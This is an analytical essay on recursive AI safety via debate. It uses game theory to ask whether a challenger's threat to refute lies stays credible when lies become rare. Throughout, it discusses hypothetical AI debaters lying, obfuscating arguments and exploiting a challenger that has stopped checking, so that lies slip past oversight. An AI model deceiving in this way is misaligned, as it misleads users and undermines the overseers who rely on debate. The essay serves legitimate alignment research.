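# Off-path play and credible challenges in recursive AI debate

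## How a recursive debate works and why its challenges are rarely used

AI safety via debate is a proposal for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two systems argue over an answer, a judge decides which argued better, and the verdict is the reward used to train both. In a recursive debate, one debater supports an answer with smaller claims, the other picks one of those claims to dispute, and the two then debate only that claim. This repeats until the remaining claim is small enough for the judge to decide unaided.

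Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 20. The answerer, conventionally called Alice, says there are eight and supports this with two true subclaims, that there are four primes up to 10 and four more from 11 to 20. The challenger, Bob, can accept her answer or challenge a subclaim, which makes that subclaim the next thing they debate. A challenge wouldn't help him here, because Alice can support either subclaim with smaller counts that are also correct.

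Now suppose Alice had said nine. Her subclaims would have to add up to nine, so at least one would be false. Say she claims there are five primes up to 10, and Bob challenges that. Alice must then split the five, perhaps into three primes up to 5 and two from 6 to 10, and Bob challenges the count from 6 to 10. The judge checks those five numbers, finds that only 7 is prime, and Alice loses. If she expects this, she does better to say eight, and the challenge that would have defeated nine does not occur. If training works as intended, such challenges hardly ever occur.

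### The training game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the protocol. Two agents see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge who has read the exchange decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The agents train by self-play, as the Go program AlphaZero did, playing against copies of themselves and shifting toward whatever wins. The protocol relies on an empirical assumption that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, lying should lose more often than it wins, and the reward pushes both debaters toward honesty.

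The first example in "AI safety via debate" is about choosing a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska, Bob counters with Bali, Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater resigns because they see no further statement that would change the judge's mind. The debaters never discuss the beaches, the temperatures or the case for Hawaii. The full reason for an answer is a tree of every claim, objection and reply, which is far too large for anyone to read. A debate follows one path through this tree, and if both debaters are strong enough to choose their best arguments, the end of that path is evidence about the rest of the tree.

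Counting primes shows how much reading recursive debate can save. In Irving and colleagues' version, Alice states how many primes are in a range and in its lower half, Bob points to the half that contains the lie, and they repeat this until one number remains. The judge then tests whether that number is prime. A range of a million numbers takes about twenty steps. If Alice's first count is true, Bob has "no winning response". In their analogy with complexity theory, a judge limited to polynomial-time computation can settle any question in PSPACE (problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory) if both debaters play optimally.

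After training, the system can state its answer without a debate, so a user might never see one. What the system learned over the whole run of debates therefore matters, and a single transcript proves little. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with people as the debaters, told Filan, the host of the AXRP podcast, that a win is evidence for an answer only if the losing debater was really bringing up the relevant criticisms. She also expected that people would not need to judge every debate, because a second model could learn to imitate their verdicts and hand out the rewards.

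### One round, from claim to verdict

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) set out debate rules that made the recursion explicit. The rules came out of debates between people, mostly on puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, in which one debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Free-form debates fell short of that target. Dishonest debaters pretended not to understand awkward questions, asked new ones to buy time, and steered the judge away from the weak part of their case. So the team wrote rules that prevent a debater from changing the subject.

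At the start of a round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. In the team's worked example, the claim is that there are nine primes up to 20, and the objection is that there are eight. Both debaters write at the same time, each giving two to four supporting claims in an argument of at most 250 characters. Each then reads the other's argument and writes as many objections as fit in another 250 characters. An objection may target one supporting claim or the argument's structure, for instance by arguing that the supporting claims could all be true and the conclusion still false.

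Next, each debater goes through the objections to their own argument and either concedes or contests each one. (Barnes and colleagues call contesting an objection "challenging" it, which is different from Bob's challenge to a claim.) A conceded objection becomes part of the argument it was aimed at, so a dishonest debater who concedes leaves the flaw visible. If any contested objections remain, the debate recurses on exactly one of them. A new round starts with that objection and the claim it targets, and whoever wins that round wins the whole game, however good the rest of the loser's case was. The team did not settle who should choose which objection to pursue. As a precaution, they let the dishonest player choose, reasoning that rules that work in that case would also work if the choice were more favorable to the honest player.

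In the primes example, the debate narrows from nine against eight, to five against four for the primes up to 10, to two against one for those "between 5 and 10". The dishonest debater means to exploit the ambiguity of that last phrase. If the interval includes 5, then "two" is right, because both 5 and 7 are in it, but 5 is counted twice, since it is also among the primes up to 5. The rules therefore allow cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent wrote the claim. When asked to define the interval, the copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. Under that definition 5 is counted only once, and the count of two is false.

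The judge decides the debate when it reaches its depth limit or when no contested objection is left. The judge receives the transcript of all the rounds but should rule on the final, narrow claim and use the earlier rounds mainly as context. If the debate ended early, the judge is also instructed to assume that the conceded objections were probably good and that no other claim has an obvious, probably acceptable objection. Where both debaters agree on a claim, the judge may take it as true.

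The team was fairly sure that these instructions are not exactly right. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection, sound or not, that has a better than 10% chance of winning, so which objections the debaters raise depends on tactics as well as truth. Still, some rule of this kind is hard to avoid, and it makes the judge rely heavily on Bob. If Alice says eight and Bob finds nothing to dispute, the judge accepts eight largely because Bob was silent. The transcript would look the same if Bob had missed an error, or if the error lay in an argument too complicated for either debater to untangle.

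### A threat that nobody carries out

Game theory can describe moves that players plan but never make. Game theorists draw a game in which players take turns as a tree. Each branching point, or decision node, belongs to the player who moves there, each branch is a possible move, and each end point has a payoff for every player. The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) defines a strategy as "a list of choices, one for each decision node of that player". The list covers nodes that the game will never reach, even nodes that the player's own earlier choices rule out. One reason to include these nodes is that players make mistakes and need a plan for what to do next. Another is that a player's strategy can represent what the other player expects them to do. Alice's decision to be honest depends on what she expects Bob to do after a lie, so his response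 to a lie belongs in the description even if she never lies.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing only their own. When both players follow their strategies, they take a single route through the tree, called the path of play, and everything that branches away from it is off the path. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, stresses that an equilibrium includes the responses to deviations as well as the path. A threat is such a response, and it "has an influence even if it is never used".

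Some threats do not deserve to have that influence. The standard example comes from the economist Reinhard Selten. A monopolist earns $5 million a year in its market. A possible entrant can earn $1 million elsewhere. If the entrant comes in, the monopolist can share the market, and each makes $2 million, or it can start a price war, and each makes nothing. With the entrant's payoff first, in millions of dollars:

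| | Monopolist would share | Monopolist would fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Entrant comes in** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Entrant stays out** | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |

This game has two Nash equilibria in which each player follows a fixed plan. In one, the entrant comes in and the monopolist shares. In the other, the entrant stays out because the monopolist plans to fight. The entrant gets 1 by staying out and 0 by entering and being fought, while the monopolist gets 5 whatever it plans, as long as the entrant stays out. Neither player gains by changing its plan alone, even though a monopolist who actually faced an entrant would do better to share.

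Backward induction exposes the problem by solving the game from its last decision, the monopolist's choice after entry. Sharing gives the monopolist 2 and fighting gives it 0, so it shares, and the value of that node is 2 for each player. The entrant then compares 1 for staying out with 2 for entering, and enters. Only the equilibrium with entry survives. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, describe the discarded equilibrium as depending on the entrant expecting the monopolist to behave irrationally once entry had happened.

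Selten called the general form of this test subgame perfection. In a game where everyone sees every move, a subgame is a decision node together with everything that can follow from it. A pair of strategies is subgame perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including the whole game and any subgame that play never reaches. Selten's *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* explains that the concept was meant to rule out disequilibrium behaviour "on unreached subgames". The threat to fight fails in the subgame that starts with entry. It also fails if there is even a tiny chance of entry by mistake, as Rasmusen notes for a similar game, because the monopolist is then no longer indifferent between its two plans.

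Training consists of a very long series of debates, but repetition may not make a threat believable. Selten's extension of the story, the chain-store game, shows why. Suppose the monopolist has shops in two towns and meets an entrant in each, one after the other. It might tell the first entrant that a price war now will scare off the second, for a total of 0 + 5 = 5, against 2 + 2 = 4 for sharing twice. But the second entrant can work out that the monopolist will share in the second town, where it has no later entrant to deter. A price war in the first town therefore yields 0 + 2 = 2, and the same reasoning applies to any finite number of towns. Selten did not expect well-informed people to play like this, hence the title *The Chain Store Paradox*, and Kreps and Wilson later showed that a slight doubt about the monopolist's payoffs is enough to make reputation matter again. For debate, Irving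 and colleagues argue that memory of past debates does not alter optimal play because the game is zero-sum, so Bob's threat has to be credible within a single debate.

Bob's threat to challenge a lie is credible in the primes debate, at least on paper. Alice moves first, like the entrant, and lying corresponds to entering the market. Backward induction starts with the judge, who checks the numbers from 6 to 10 and rejects the claim that they include two primes. One step earlier, Bob can accept "five primes up to 10", in which case the judge takes the claim as true and Alice wins, or he can challenge it and win. He therefore challenges, so Alice does better at the start by claiming eight primes than nine. Unlike the monopolist, who loses money in a price war, Bob gains by carrying out his threat.

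Bob may become worse at catching lies when Alice rarely tells them. Backward induction assumes that the player at each node can tell which move is better. A system trained by self-play learns this largely from the positions it has played through, and how often it plays through a position depends on the position's reach probability, the chance that it comes up under the current strategies. If Alice lies in only one debate out of ten thousand, a million debates give Bob a hundred lies to practise on, spread across every kind of question and every place where a false subclaim can appear. If she never lies, he has none to practise on. Irving and colleagues briefly noted that agents might learn honesty and then forget how to defend against dishonesty.

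## What an honest equilibrium does and does not require of the challenger

An honest Alice and a Bob who can no longer catch lies can be in Nash equilibrium, because Alice already wins and Bob cannot do better by changing strategy while she is honest. A small invented game, much simpler than any real protocol, shows how little such an equilibrium requires of Bob.

Alice gives one answer, either true or a lie. Bob can tell which, and he either accepts or challenges it. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1. If Bob accepts, Alice wins whether or not her answer is true. If he challenges, he wins if the answer is a lie and loses if it is true. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, restate a protocol with a similar rule about accepting. Alice reports the steps of a computation one at a time, Bob may stop her at any step he believes is wrong, and she wins if he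 never stops her.

With Alice's payoff first, the game looks like this:

| | Bob accepts | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice tells the truth** | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |
| **Alice lies** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |

If Alice is honest and Bob accepts every answer, Alice gets +1, the most she can get. Bob gets −1, and he would also get −1 if he challenged, since her answer is true. Neither gains by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is not subgame perfect, because after a lie Bob would get −1 by accepting and +1 by challenging. Bob omits a threat he would want to carry out, whereas the equilibrium that subgame perfection rules out in Selten's entry game relies on a threat the monopolist would not want to carry out.

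Bob could also fall between passive and vigilant by challenging a lie with probability q. Lying then gives Alice (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q, and telling the truth gives her 1. Truth is at least as good for every q from 0 to 1, so an honest Alice is in equilibrium with any such q, but only q = 1 is subgame perfect. These equilibria all produce the same answers and payoffs, and differ only in what Bob would do about lies that Alice never tells.

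Alice is honest in every exact Nash equilibrium of this game, as long as Bob has some strategy that refutes lies. Suppose she lied with probability p above zero. She can guarantee herself +1 by telling the truth, so in equilibrium she must be getting +1, which leaves Bob with −1. But if Bob challenged exactly the lies, he would get p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = −1 + 2p, which is more than −1. He would gain by switching, so the pair was not in equilibrium. This argument only requires that a refuting strategy be available to Bob, not that he use it, so one can prove that Alice is honest in equilibrium and learn almost nothing about how Bob plays.

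If Bob is passive, Alice gets +1 whether or not she lies, so any small advantage to lying, such as saving effort, would be enough to make her lie.

### Why exploitability does not reveal a passive challenger

Researchers who train game-playing systems often use exploitability to measure how far a strategy is from equilibrium. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) defines it as how much more an opponent gets by playing the best response to the strategy than when both sides play an equilibrium. It is zero if and only if the strategy is part of a Nash equilibrium.

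Alice's best response to the passive Bob earns +1, the same as her equilibrium payoff, so his exploitability is zero. The same is true of a Bob who challenges every lie and a Bob who challenges only true answers, because Alice's equilibrium payoff is already the maximum and no Bob can give her more. NashConv, the sum of both players' exploitability, doesn't distinguish these Bobs either, because the honest Alice also has zero exploitability. Switching to a different equilibrium partner doesn't help, because in two-player zero-sum games, as *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) notes, a strategy from one Nash equilibrium also forms an equilibrium with the opposing strategy from any other.

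Exploitability detects a dishonest Alice. If she lies with probability p, Bob's best response earns him −1 + 2p instead of −1, so her exploitability is 2p. But it does not detect a Bob who could not counter lies if Alice started telling them.

The loss functions in the debate literature have the same gap. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard version, in which the answerer's loss over T debates is the number of verdicts against her answer, and the challenger's loss is T minus that number. If both know how the judge decides and play optimally, the answerer's loss is zero and the challenger's is T. A useless challenger would also have a loss of T against the same answerer.

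Experience with poker-like games suggests that the choice among equilibria with identical scores can matter. Programs for such games often compute a rough plan for the whole game and then refine it during play by solving a smaller auxiliary game. Kubíček and colleagues show that the auxiliary game typically has infinitely many Nash equilibria. These are equivalent within the auxiliary game but differ in exploitability when used in the full game, where positions that the auxiliary game never reaches can come up often. When Kubíček and colleagues altered the solving algorithms to play sensibly in those positions too, exploitability fell by more than half in some benchmark games. In *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2025) found that their training loop approached equilibrium faster in a bargaining game and a card-game variant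 when it developed new strategies against subgame perfect equilibria rather than ordinary Nash equilibria. Neither result is about debate.

In the worked game, the gap arises because Alice wins by default. In Irving and colleagues' original game, both debaters state an answer. Suppose that two honest debaters each win half the time, for an average payoff of 0, and that a lie beats an honest answer unless the other debater refutes it. If Bob refutes a lie with probability q, lying gives Alice 1 − 2q and honesty gives her 0, so she stays honest only if Bob refutes at least half of her lies. A passive Bob is no longer part of any Nash equilibrium, and his exploitability is 1. A Bob who would miss up to half of all lies can still be part of a Nash equilibrium, but not of a subgame-perfect one.

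### What happens when checking takes effort

So far we have assumed that Bob knows, without any work, whether Alice is lying. In practice he has to work to find out, and Alice has to work to get the answer right. Suppose honest work lowers Alice's payoff by c, and checking and challenging together lower Bob's by k, where c and k are both smaller than the 2-point difference between winning and losing. Bob must now decide whether to check before he knows whether the answer is true.

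| | Bob accepts | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice is honest** | 1 − c, −1 | 1 − c, −1 − k |
| **Alice lies** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 − k |

If Alice is always honest, Bob saves k by accepting. If Bob always accepts, Alice saves c by lying. If Alice always lies, Bob does better by challenging, and if Bob always challenges, Alice does better by being honest. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so both players randomise in equilibrium, and each must be indifferent between their two options.

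Suppose Alice lies with probability p. Bob gets −1 if he accepts. If he challenges, he gets 1 − k if she lied and −1 − k if she didn't, so his expected payoff is p(1 − k) + (1 − p)(−1 − k) = −1 − k + 2p. He is indifferent between accepting and challenging when **p = k/2**.

Suppose Bob challenges with probability q. Alice gets 1 − c if she is honest. If she lies, she gets −1 when he challenges and 1 when he doesn't, an average of 1 − 2q. These payoffs are equal when q = c/2.

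With c = 0.1 and k = 0.02, Alice lies in 1% of debates and Bob challenges in 5%. In a million debates, Alice lies 10,000 times. Bob challenges 50,000 answers, of which about 500 are lies, and accepts the other 9,500 lies. Although he challenges mostly true answers and accepts nearly every lie, neither player could do better by changing strategy alone.

Alice's rate of lying depends on Bob's cost of checking, and Bob's rate of challenging depends on Alice's cost of honest work. If the cost of honest work halved, Alice would lie as often as before, and Bob would challenge half as often. Halving the rate of lying requires halving the cost of checking or doubling the 2 points at stake. The same pattern appears in the inspection game, in which citizens choose whether to commit a crime and police choose whether to inspect. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central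 Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025), the equilibrium crime rate is the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for catching a criminal. The size of the punishment affects how often the police inspect, but not the crime rate.

Blockchain designers face a version of this problem that is closer to debate. On some systems, a validator posts the result of a computation, and the result stands unless another validator successfully challenges it. In *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, Mamageishvili and Felten (2023) model a checker who pays C to check a claim, earns R for exposing a false one and loses L for letting one through. They find that false claims occur at a rate of C/(R + L). Setting C = k, R = 2 and L = 0 gives k/2 again. In their numerical example, checking costs $1, the reward is $1 million and the loss is $100,000, so fewer than one claim in a million is false. The checker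 still checks about 99.9% of claims, because an undetected lie would let the other validator steal $1 billion. In the debate example, Bob checks only 5% because Alice has so little to gain from lying.

If honest work is costly but checking is free, an honest equilibrium requires Bob to challenge at least c/2 of the time, because Alice would otherwise lie to save c. If checking is costly but honest work is free, Bob never challenges in equilibrium, and Alice can lie at any rate up to k/2 without giving him a reason to start. *opML* (2024), a proposal for verifying machine-learning computations on a blockchain, warns of the same problem, usually called the verifier's dilemma. If false results occur less often than the threshold, a rational validator never checks, so nobody catches them.

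A learning process may not settle at the mixed equilibrium, either. Ishikawa and Fontanari model large populations that shift toward whichever behaviour has the higher payoff, and crime and inspection rates circle the equilibrium indefinitely. In finite populations, chance eventually eliminates one behaviour. When there are far fewer inspectors than citizens, which behaviour disappears depends on the starting point. If crime starts below the level at which inspecting is worthwhile, the population ends up consisting entirely of criminals. Neural networks trained by gradient descent are not populations of imitators, so the details may not carry over. But the way that outcome arises should worry designers of debate, because the inspectors stop inspecting while crime is rare.

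Subgame perfection also constrains play much less here, because the position after a lie counts as a subgame only if Bob can tell that he is in it. If truth and lie look the same to him, the two positions belong to one information set, a group of positions a player cannot tell apart, and no subgame starts inside it. Irving and colleagues gave a related reason for talking about Nash equilibria instead of optimal play. A debater with limited capacity can make a game of perfect information behave like one of imperfect information. For example, Bob can read all of Alice's argument and still not know that it is false.

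### Wanting to challenge and being able to

A credible challenge is one that Bob would want to make after a lie and could make successfully. The rules of the game can fairly easily make him want to. In a zero-sum game, every point Alice loses is a point Bob gains, so if challenging carries no penalty, he ends up 2 points better off by challenging a lie he sees, and he loses nothing by challenging when he can't tell whether Alice lied.

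If finding out whether Alice lied lowers Bob's payoff by k, he wants to check only if he thinks the chance of a lie is above k/2. After Alice has been honest for a long time, he has good reason to think it isn't, so he no longer wants to check. If he could see lies without checking and only challenging lowered his payoff, he would still challenge every lie as long as he lost less than 2 by doing so.

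Ability is harder to obtain, because Bob can be rewarded for finding a flaw and still not know where it is. Suppose a challenge to a lie succeeds with probability a, instead of always. Repeating the calculation gives p = k/(2a) and q = c/(2a). With c and k unchanged and a = 50%, Alice lies in 2% of debates and Bob challenges in 10%. If a falls below 5%, Alice always lies, because her expected loss from lying is less than the 0.1 she saves, even when Bob challenges every answer. If a falls below 1%, Bob stops challenging, because his expected gain from a challenge is less than the 0.02 he loses by making it, even when every answer is a lie.

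Success rates that low are easy to produce. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses an example that goes back to Barnes. Let x be the product of two very large primes, and suppose Alice claims that x is prime. Both debaters can quickly find out that this is false with a standard test. Alice splits the possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Bob knows that one of these claims must be false, but to find out which, he would have to factor x, and no efficient way to do that is known. Alice doesn't know which claim is false either. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into subclaims that nobody can check.

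Bob can still guess where the flaw is. If Alice splits each claim into ten and the debate lasts three rounds, he finds it about once in a thousand attempts. Without effort costs, honesty is still Alice's best strategy in theory, since lying earns her 0.998 on average instead of 1. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that it would take about a thousand such debates for Bob to catch one flaw, and that with larger arguments he would catch flaws too rarely to provide a useful training signal. With the effort costs above, Bob would not challenge at all.

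Even when a good challenge exists and someone could compute it, training may not find it. Lechner and colleagues criticise earlier theory for overlooking this. The usual theorems show that the answerer has a winning strategy exactly when her answer is correct, but not that a learner can find that strategy. In their model, the debaters must learn the judge's rule from verdicts. They construct cases in which competing debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Competition gives Bob a reason to look for a flaw, but in these cases it also keeps him from learning what the judge would count as one.

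### How much an approximate equilibrium allows

Real training stops near an equilibrium at best, so in practice it matters how loosely "near" is defined. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the usual measurable condition, that a pair of strategies is an ε-Nash equilibrium if its NashConv is at most ε.

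In the version without effort costs, suppose that ε is 0.02, Bob is passive, and Alice lies in a fraction p of debates. Alice can't gain by switching strategies, and Bob would gain 2 points in each debate where she lies, or 2p on average, so the pair is an ε-Nash equilibrium as long as p is at most 1%. This limits how often Alice misleads the judge on average, but if one question in a hundred is about a particular subject, she can lie about that subject every time. The limit also holds only for this Alice. Because Bob is still passive, a different Alice, or the same one after more training, could lie in every debate and win them all.

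*Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (2010) defines an ε-subgame perfect equilibrium by applying the tolerance at every position, including those that play doesn't reach, and this changes the result. If Bob challenges a lie with probability q, he could gain 2(1 − q) by always challenging. This gain can be at most 0.02, so he has to challenge at least 99% of lies. Alice can then lie in only about 1% of debates before her own losses exceed ε, so about one answer in ten thousand is an accepted lie, instead of one in a hundred. Bob loses 2 points whenever he accepts a lie, but the Nash version multiplies this loss by the probability that the lie occurs, so a mistake in a very rare position counts for almost nothing.

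*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) has to rely on the weaker kind of closeness. A safety case is a developer's structured argument that a system is safe to use. Two of the sketch's key claims are that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, and that in such an equilibrium the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases. If those claims hold, the worked game suggests that they are enough to bound Alice's errors on questions like those she was trained on, but they would not establish that Bob could catch her if she changed.

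### What the formal papers assume about the challenger

Papers that define debate mathematically differ in what they require of Bob, and some require more than an honest Nash equilibrium. Irving and colleagues hoped that in all Nash equilibria both agents would tell the truth and look for counterarguments that the other had missed. The worked game supports the hope that Alice will tell the truth, but if acceptance gives Alice the win, a passive Bob does not look for counterarguments. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) measures the quality of a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer, so Bob's unused replies matter only through their effect on which answer is most persuasive.

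Another group of definitions concerns what honest players could do. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, a protocol works for a problem if the honest debater can force the correct verdict whatever the other debater does. In their basic construction, Alice writes down the value of every gate in a logic circuit, and Bob either accepts or points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer and three bits of the computation, which comes to 13 bits for a circuit of 1,024 gates. The judge can read so little only because Bob has checked the rest, and if Bob accepts everything, the judge rules for Alice every time.

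The definition in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, has two parts. Completeness means that an honest Alice with a correct answer usually wins against any Bob. Soundness means that if the answer is wrong, one particular honest Bob usually wins against any Alice, even one with unlimited computing power. This Bob is clearly able to challenge, but the definition only guarantees that he exists. Whether training produces him matters more here than in Irving and colleagues' proposal, which would let the trained system answer without a debate. The doubly-efficient plan is to run the protocol whenever someone uses the system and to trust Alice's output as long as Bob raises no objection.

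The prover-estimator paper gets closer to requiring credible responses. Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's subclaims, and Alice decides which one to pursue. The goal is for every equilibrium of the game to lead Alice to answer almost all questions correctly, and the paper proves this for approximate Stackelberg equilibria. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees it and responds. With Alice as leader, the definition requires Bob to have a nearly best response to every strategy she could choose, including the dishonest ones she doesn't choose. In the worked game, this would rule out passivity, because Bob would have to challenge an Alice who always lies.

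However, Bob's response may be different for each Alice. The authors construct a suitable Bob only once Alice's strategy is fixed, and they note that his guarantee holds on average over questions. A training run has only one Bob at a time, and his response to an honest Alice may not work against a dishonest one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes this dependence with a protocol in which a single strategy is best for Bob against every Alice. Against an honest Alice, though, he still does equally well playing carelessly, since she wins whatever he does.

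Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, assumes subgame perfection. Several agents who all know the right answer state their answers in turn, each having heard the earlier ones. If they agree, there is no debate and the human takes their answer. If they disagree, they present evidence, and the human chooses. Each agent wants the human to pick its answer and, in the main case, slightly prefers that the human be wrong. When there are two possible answers and the evidence slightly favours the true one, the true answer wins a tie.

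With two agents, backward induction starts with the second. If the first agent lied, the second could repeat the lie and have a half chance that the human selects it. If it told the truth instead, it would create a tie, which the truth wins in debate, so the human would certainly select it. The second agent therefore prefers to be honest. The first agent expects this and tells the truth, and the second does too. Because they agree, no debate takes place, and the second agent never has to give the reply that keeps the first honest.

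Subgame perfection does not guarantee honesty by itself. Sornwanee shows that all the agents tell the truth if there is an even number of them, and all lie if the number is odd. Both results assume that the agents reason correctly about replies that nobody makes. Sornwanee justifies this assumption by arguing that the reasoning is not complex, so a superintelligent system probably can and will do it.

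## The view that training keeps the challenge credible

Sornwanee expects superintelligent agents to use reasoning to work out replies they never have to make. The 2018 debate proposal relies on training instead. Irving and colleagues hoped that, if lying is harder than refuting a lie, self-play could find approximate Nash equilibria of the debate game, as it had found strong play in Go. They assumed that training is stable around those equilibria, an assumption that matters a great deal for Bob.

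Stability here means that small departures correct themselves. If Alice starts to lie slightly more often, or Bob starts to miss more lies, the rewards push them both back. If training works like this, ordinary self-play keeps Bob's threat credible without extra practice.

### How a drift toward lying could correct itself

In the simple game where Bob either accepts Alice's answer or challenges it, Alice earns 1 for the truth and 1 − 2q for a lie, where q is the chance that Bob catches the lie. If lack of practice cuts q to 10%, a lie still earns only 0.8 on average, so Bob still deters her from lying. The same is true for any q above zero if honest work doesn't reduce Alice's payoff, and for any q above c/2 if it reduces her payoff by c.

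He also gets more practice when he needs it. If Alice goes from lying in one debate in ten thousand to one in a hundred, he sees a hundred times as many lies, and he gains 2 points for each one he learns to catch.

Alice is also out of practice at lying. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski argued in the comments under his essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020) that a debater settled in honesty would have to "invent the whole art of lying in one gradient descent step", meaning one small adjustment of the network's weights. Her first lies should therefore be clumsy, and Bob might expose them even if he is out of practice. Demski offered this argument as the best version of an assumption he had been making, and became less confident in debate after spelling it out.

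Irving and colleagues gave a reason to think that Bob will at least notice a lie. In self-play, both debaters can run on the same weights, so Bob knows whatever Alice knows. They also suggested letting each debater read the other's activations (its internal signals) from earlier turns, which they thought would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". They expected self-play to provide its own curriculum, since Alice at first only has to beat a Bob who plays at random, and each debater's task gets harder as the other improves.

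### The cycle that could undo it

Irving and colleagues also described how training might fail. Both debaters learn to be honest and to point out flaws. Once they are honest, they forget how to point out flaws, or at least lies. Then one of them goes back to lying "and wins for a while".

In the simple game, this is the case where q has fallen to zero. The reward no longer pushes Alice toward the truth, and lies can become more common until Bob relearns how to catch them. In the meantime, anyone who used the system's answers without a debate would have no protection.

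A possible remedy is to train each debater against a pool of opponents saved from different stages of training, so that Bob still faces earlier versions of Alice that lied. Irving and colleagues noted that this isn't guaranteed to work and isn't always necessary. The first version of AlphaGo used such a pool, but later versions did not. They knew of no theory that explained why self-play should converge stably to optimal play, and their optimism rested mainly on self-play's record in games.

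Go may be an easier case than debate because two Go players always want different results, so each has to keep attacking and defending, however good they both become. Debaters who agree on an answer might have nothing left to argue about.

Their remark about a debater that learns to manipulate the judge also applies to lying. Training is safer if the debaters stay honest throughout, and also if debate can correct a sudden large defection. They wrote that a system that is safe only for the first reason is "probably not stable under large perturbations". If Bob forgot how to challenge, the system would be safe only for the first reason.

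### Why the losing debater keeps arguing

Demski's essay proposed a scoring rule that is not zero-sum, under which a losing debater would rather concede than keep arguing. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, defended the zero-sum rule in the discussion that followed. Shah's argument is about equilibrium, but its consequence for training is probably the best reason to think Bob keeps getting practice.

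Shah assumes that every correct answer has a finite tree of subclaims, and that the judge can check each end point and each step that combines subclaims into a larger claim. Suppose Alice moves first and honestly states the answer and the true subclaims that support it. Bob has to dispute one of the subclaims or concede, and each dispute takes the debate one level closer to an end point. When the debate reaches an end point, the judge checks it and rules for Alice. Alice always wins by being honest, so no other strategy can do better.

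Bob is in a different position, because Alice has already taken the winning side. In Shah's equilibrium, Alice is honest and Bob does "whatever is necessary to have a chance at success". Demski had described zero-sum debate similarly, with the first player giving the best answer and the second looking for a plausible lie. If both are right, Bob keeps raising false objections to true answers even after Alice becomes honest, and someone has to deal with them.

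The zero-sum rule only makes Bob indifferent between conceding and raising a hopeless objection. But if a false objection to a true answer succeeds with probability f, because Alice defends badly or the judge makes a mistake, objecting earns Bob −1 + 2f on average. With f at 1%, that is −0.98, compared with −1 for conceding. Over millions of debates, this slight advantage may be enough to teach him to object every time. Demski similarly argued that a habit of lying only when one would otherwise concede could spread as long as opponents sometimes fail to refute the lies.

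Bob therefore has a reason to make false objections only if some of them succeed. If the effort of objecting lowers his payoff by k, he makes them only when 2f is greater than k, so with k at 0.02 he stops once fewer than one in a hundred succeeds. If objecting takes no effort and f reaches zero, he is indifferent between objecting and not objecting.

Shah also said that the argument is cleanest for debates of unlimited length. With a length limit, some true answers have trees too deep for the debate to reach an end point, so Alice is no longer sure to win. If every argument, true or false, has some convincing reply, honesty is only one of several equilibria.

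### What each format gives the debaters to practise

The number of false statements the debaters encounter depends on who chooses the answers and when. The table gives this number for 1,000 debates in which debaters choose the truth whenever they are free to choose an answer and have no true answer to oppose.

| Format | False statements in 1,000 debates | Skill that gets practice | Does the format deter a chosen lie? |
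|---|---|---|---|
| Free answers, given in turn | No false answers from Alice, up to 1,000 false objections from Bob | Defending the truth against a false objection | Yes, if Bob can expose it |
| Free answers, given simultaneously | Almost none | Neither | Yes, if the honest debater wins at least half of the disagreements |
| Assigned sides | 1,000 wrong answers | Defending the truth and exposing a lie | No, because nobody chooses an answer |

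Shah's argument applies when the debaters choose their answers freely and in turn. If Alice says there are eight primes up to 20, Bob can still say nine and claim that five of them are no greater than 10. Alice then has to find the false subclaim and challenge it. Bob would have to do the same if Alice had said nine, and if one network plays both roles, her practice may make him better at it.

That only works if Bob has to argue for his objection. In a stricter recursive protocol, he just points at one of Alice's subclaims and says it is wrong. Alice replies by splitting the true claim into smaller true claims. She gets better at defending true claims, but neither debater learns to expose a false one, because there are none to find.

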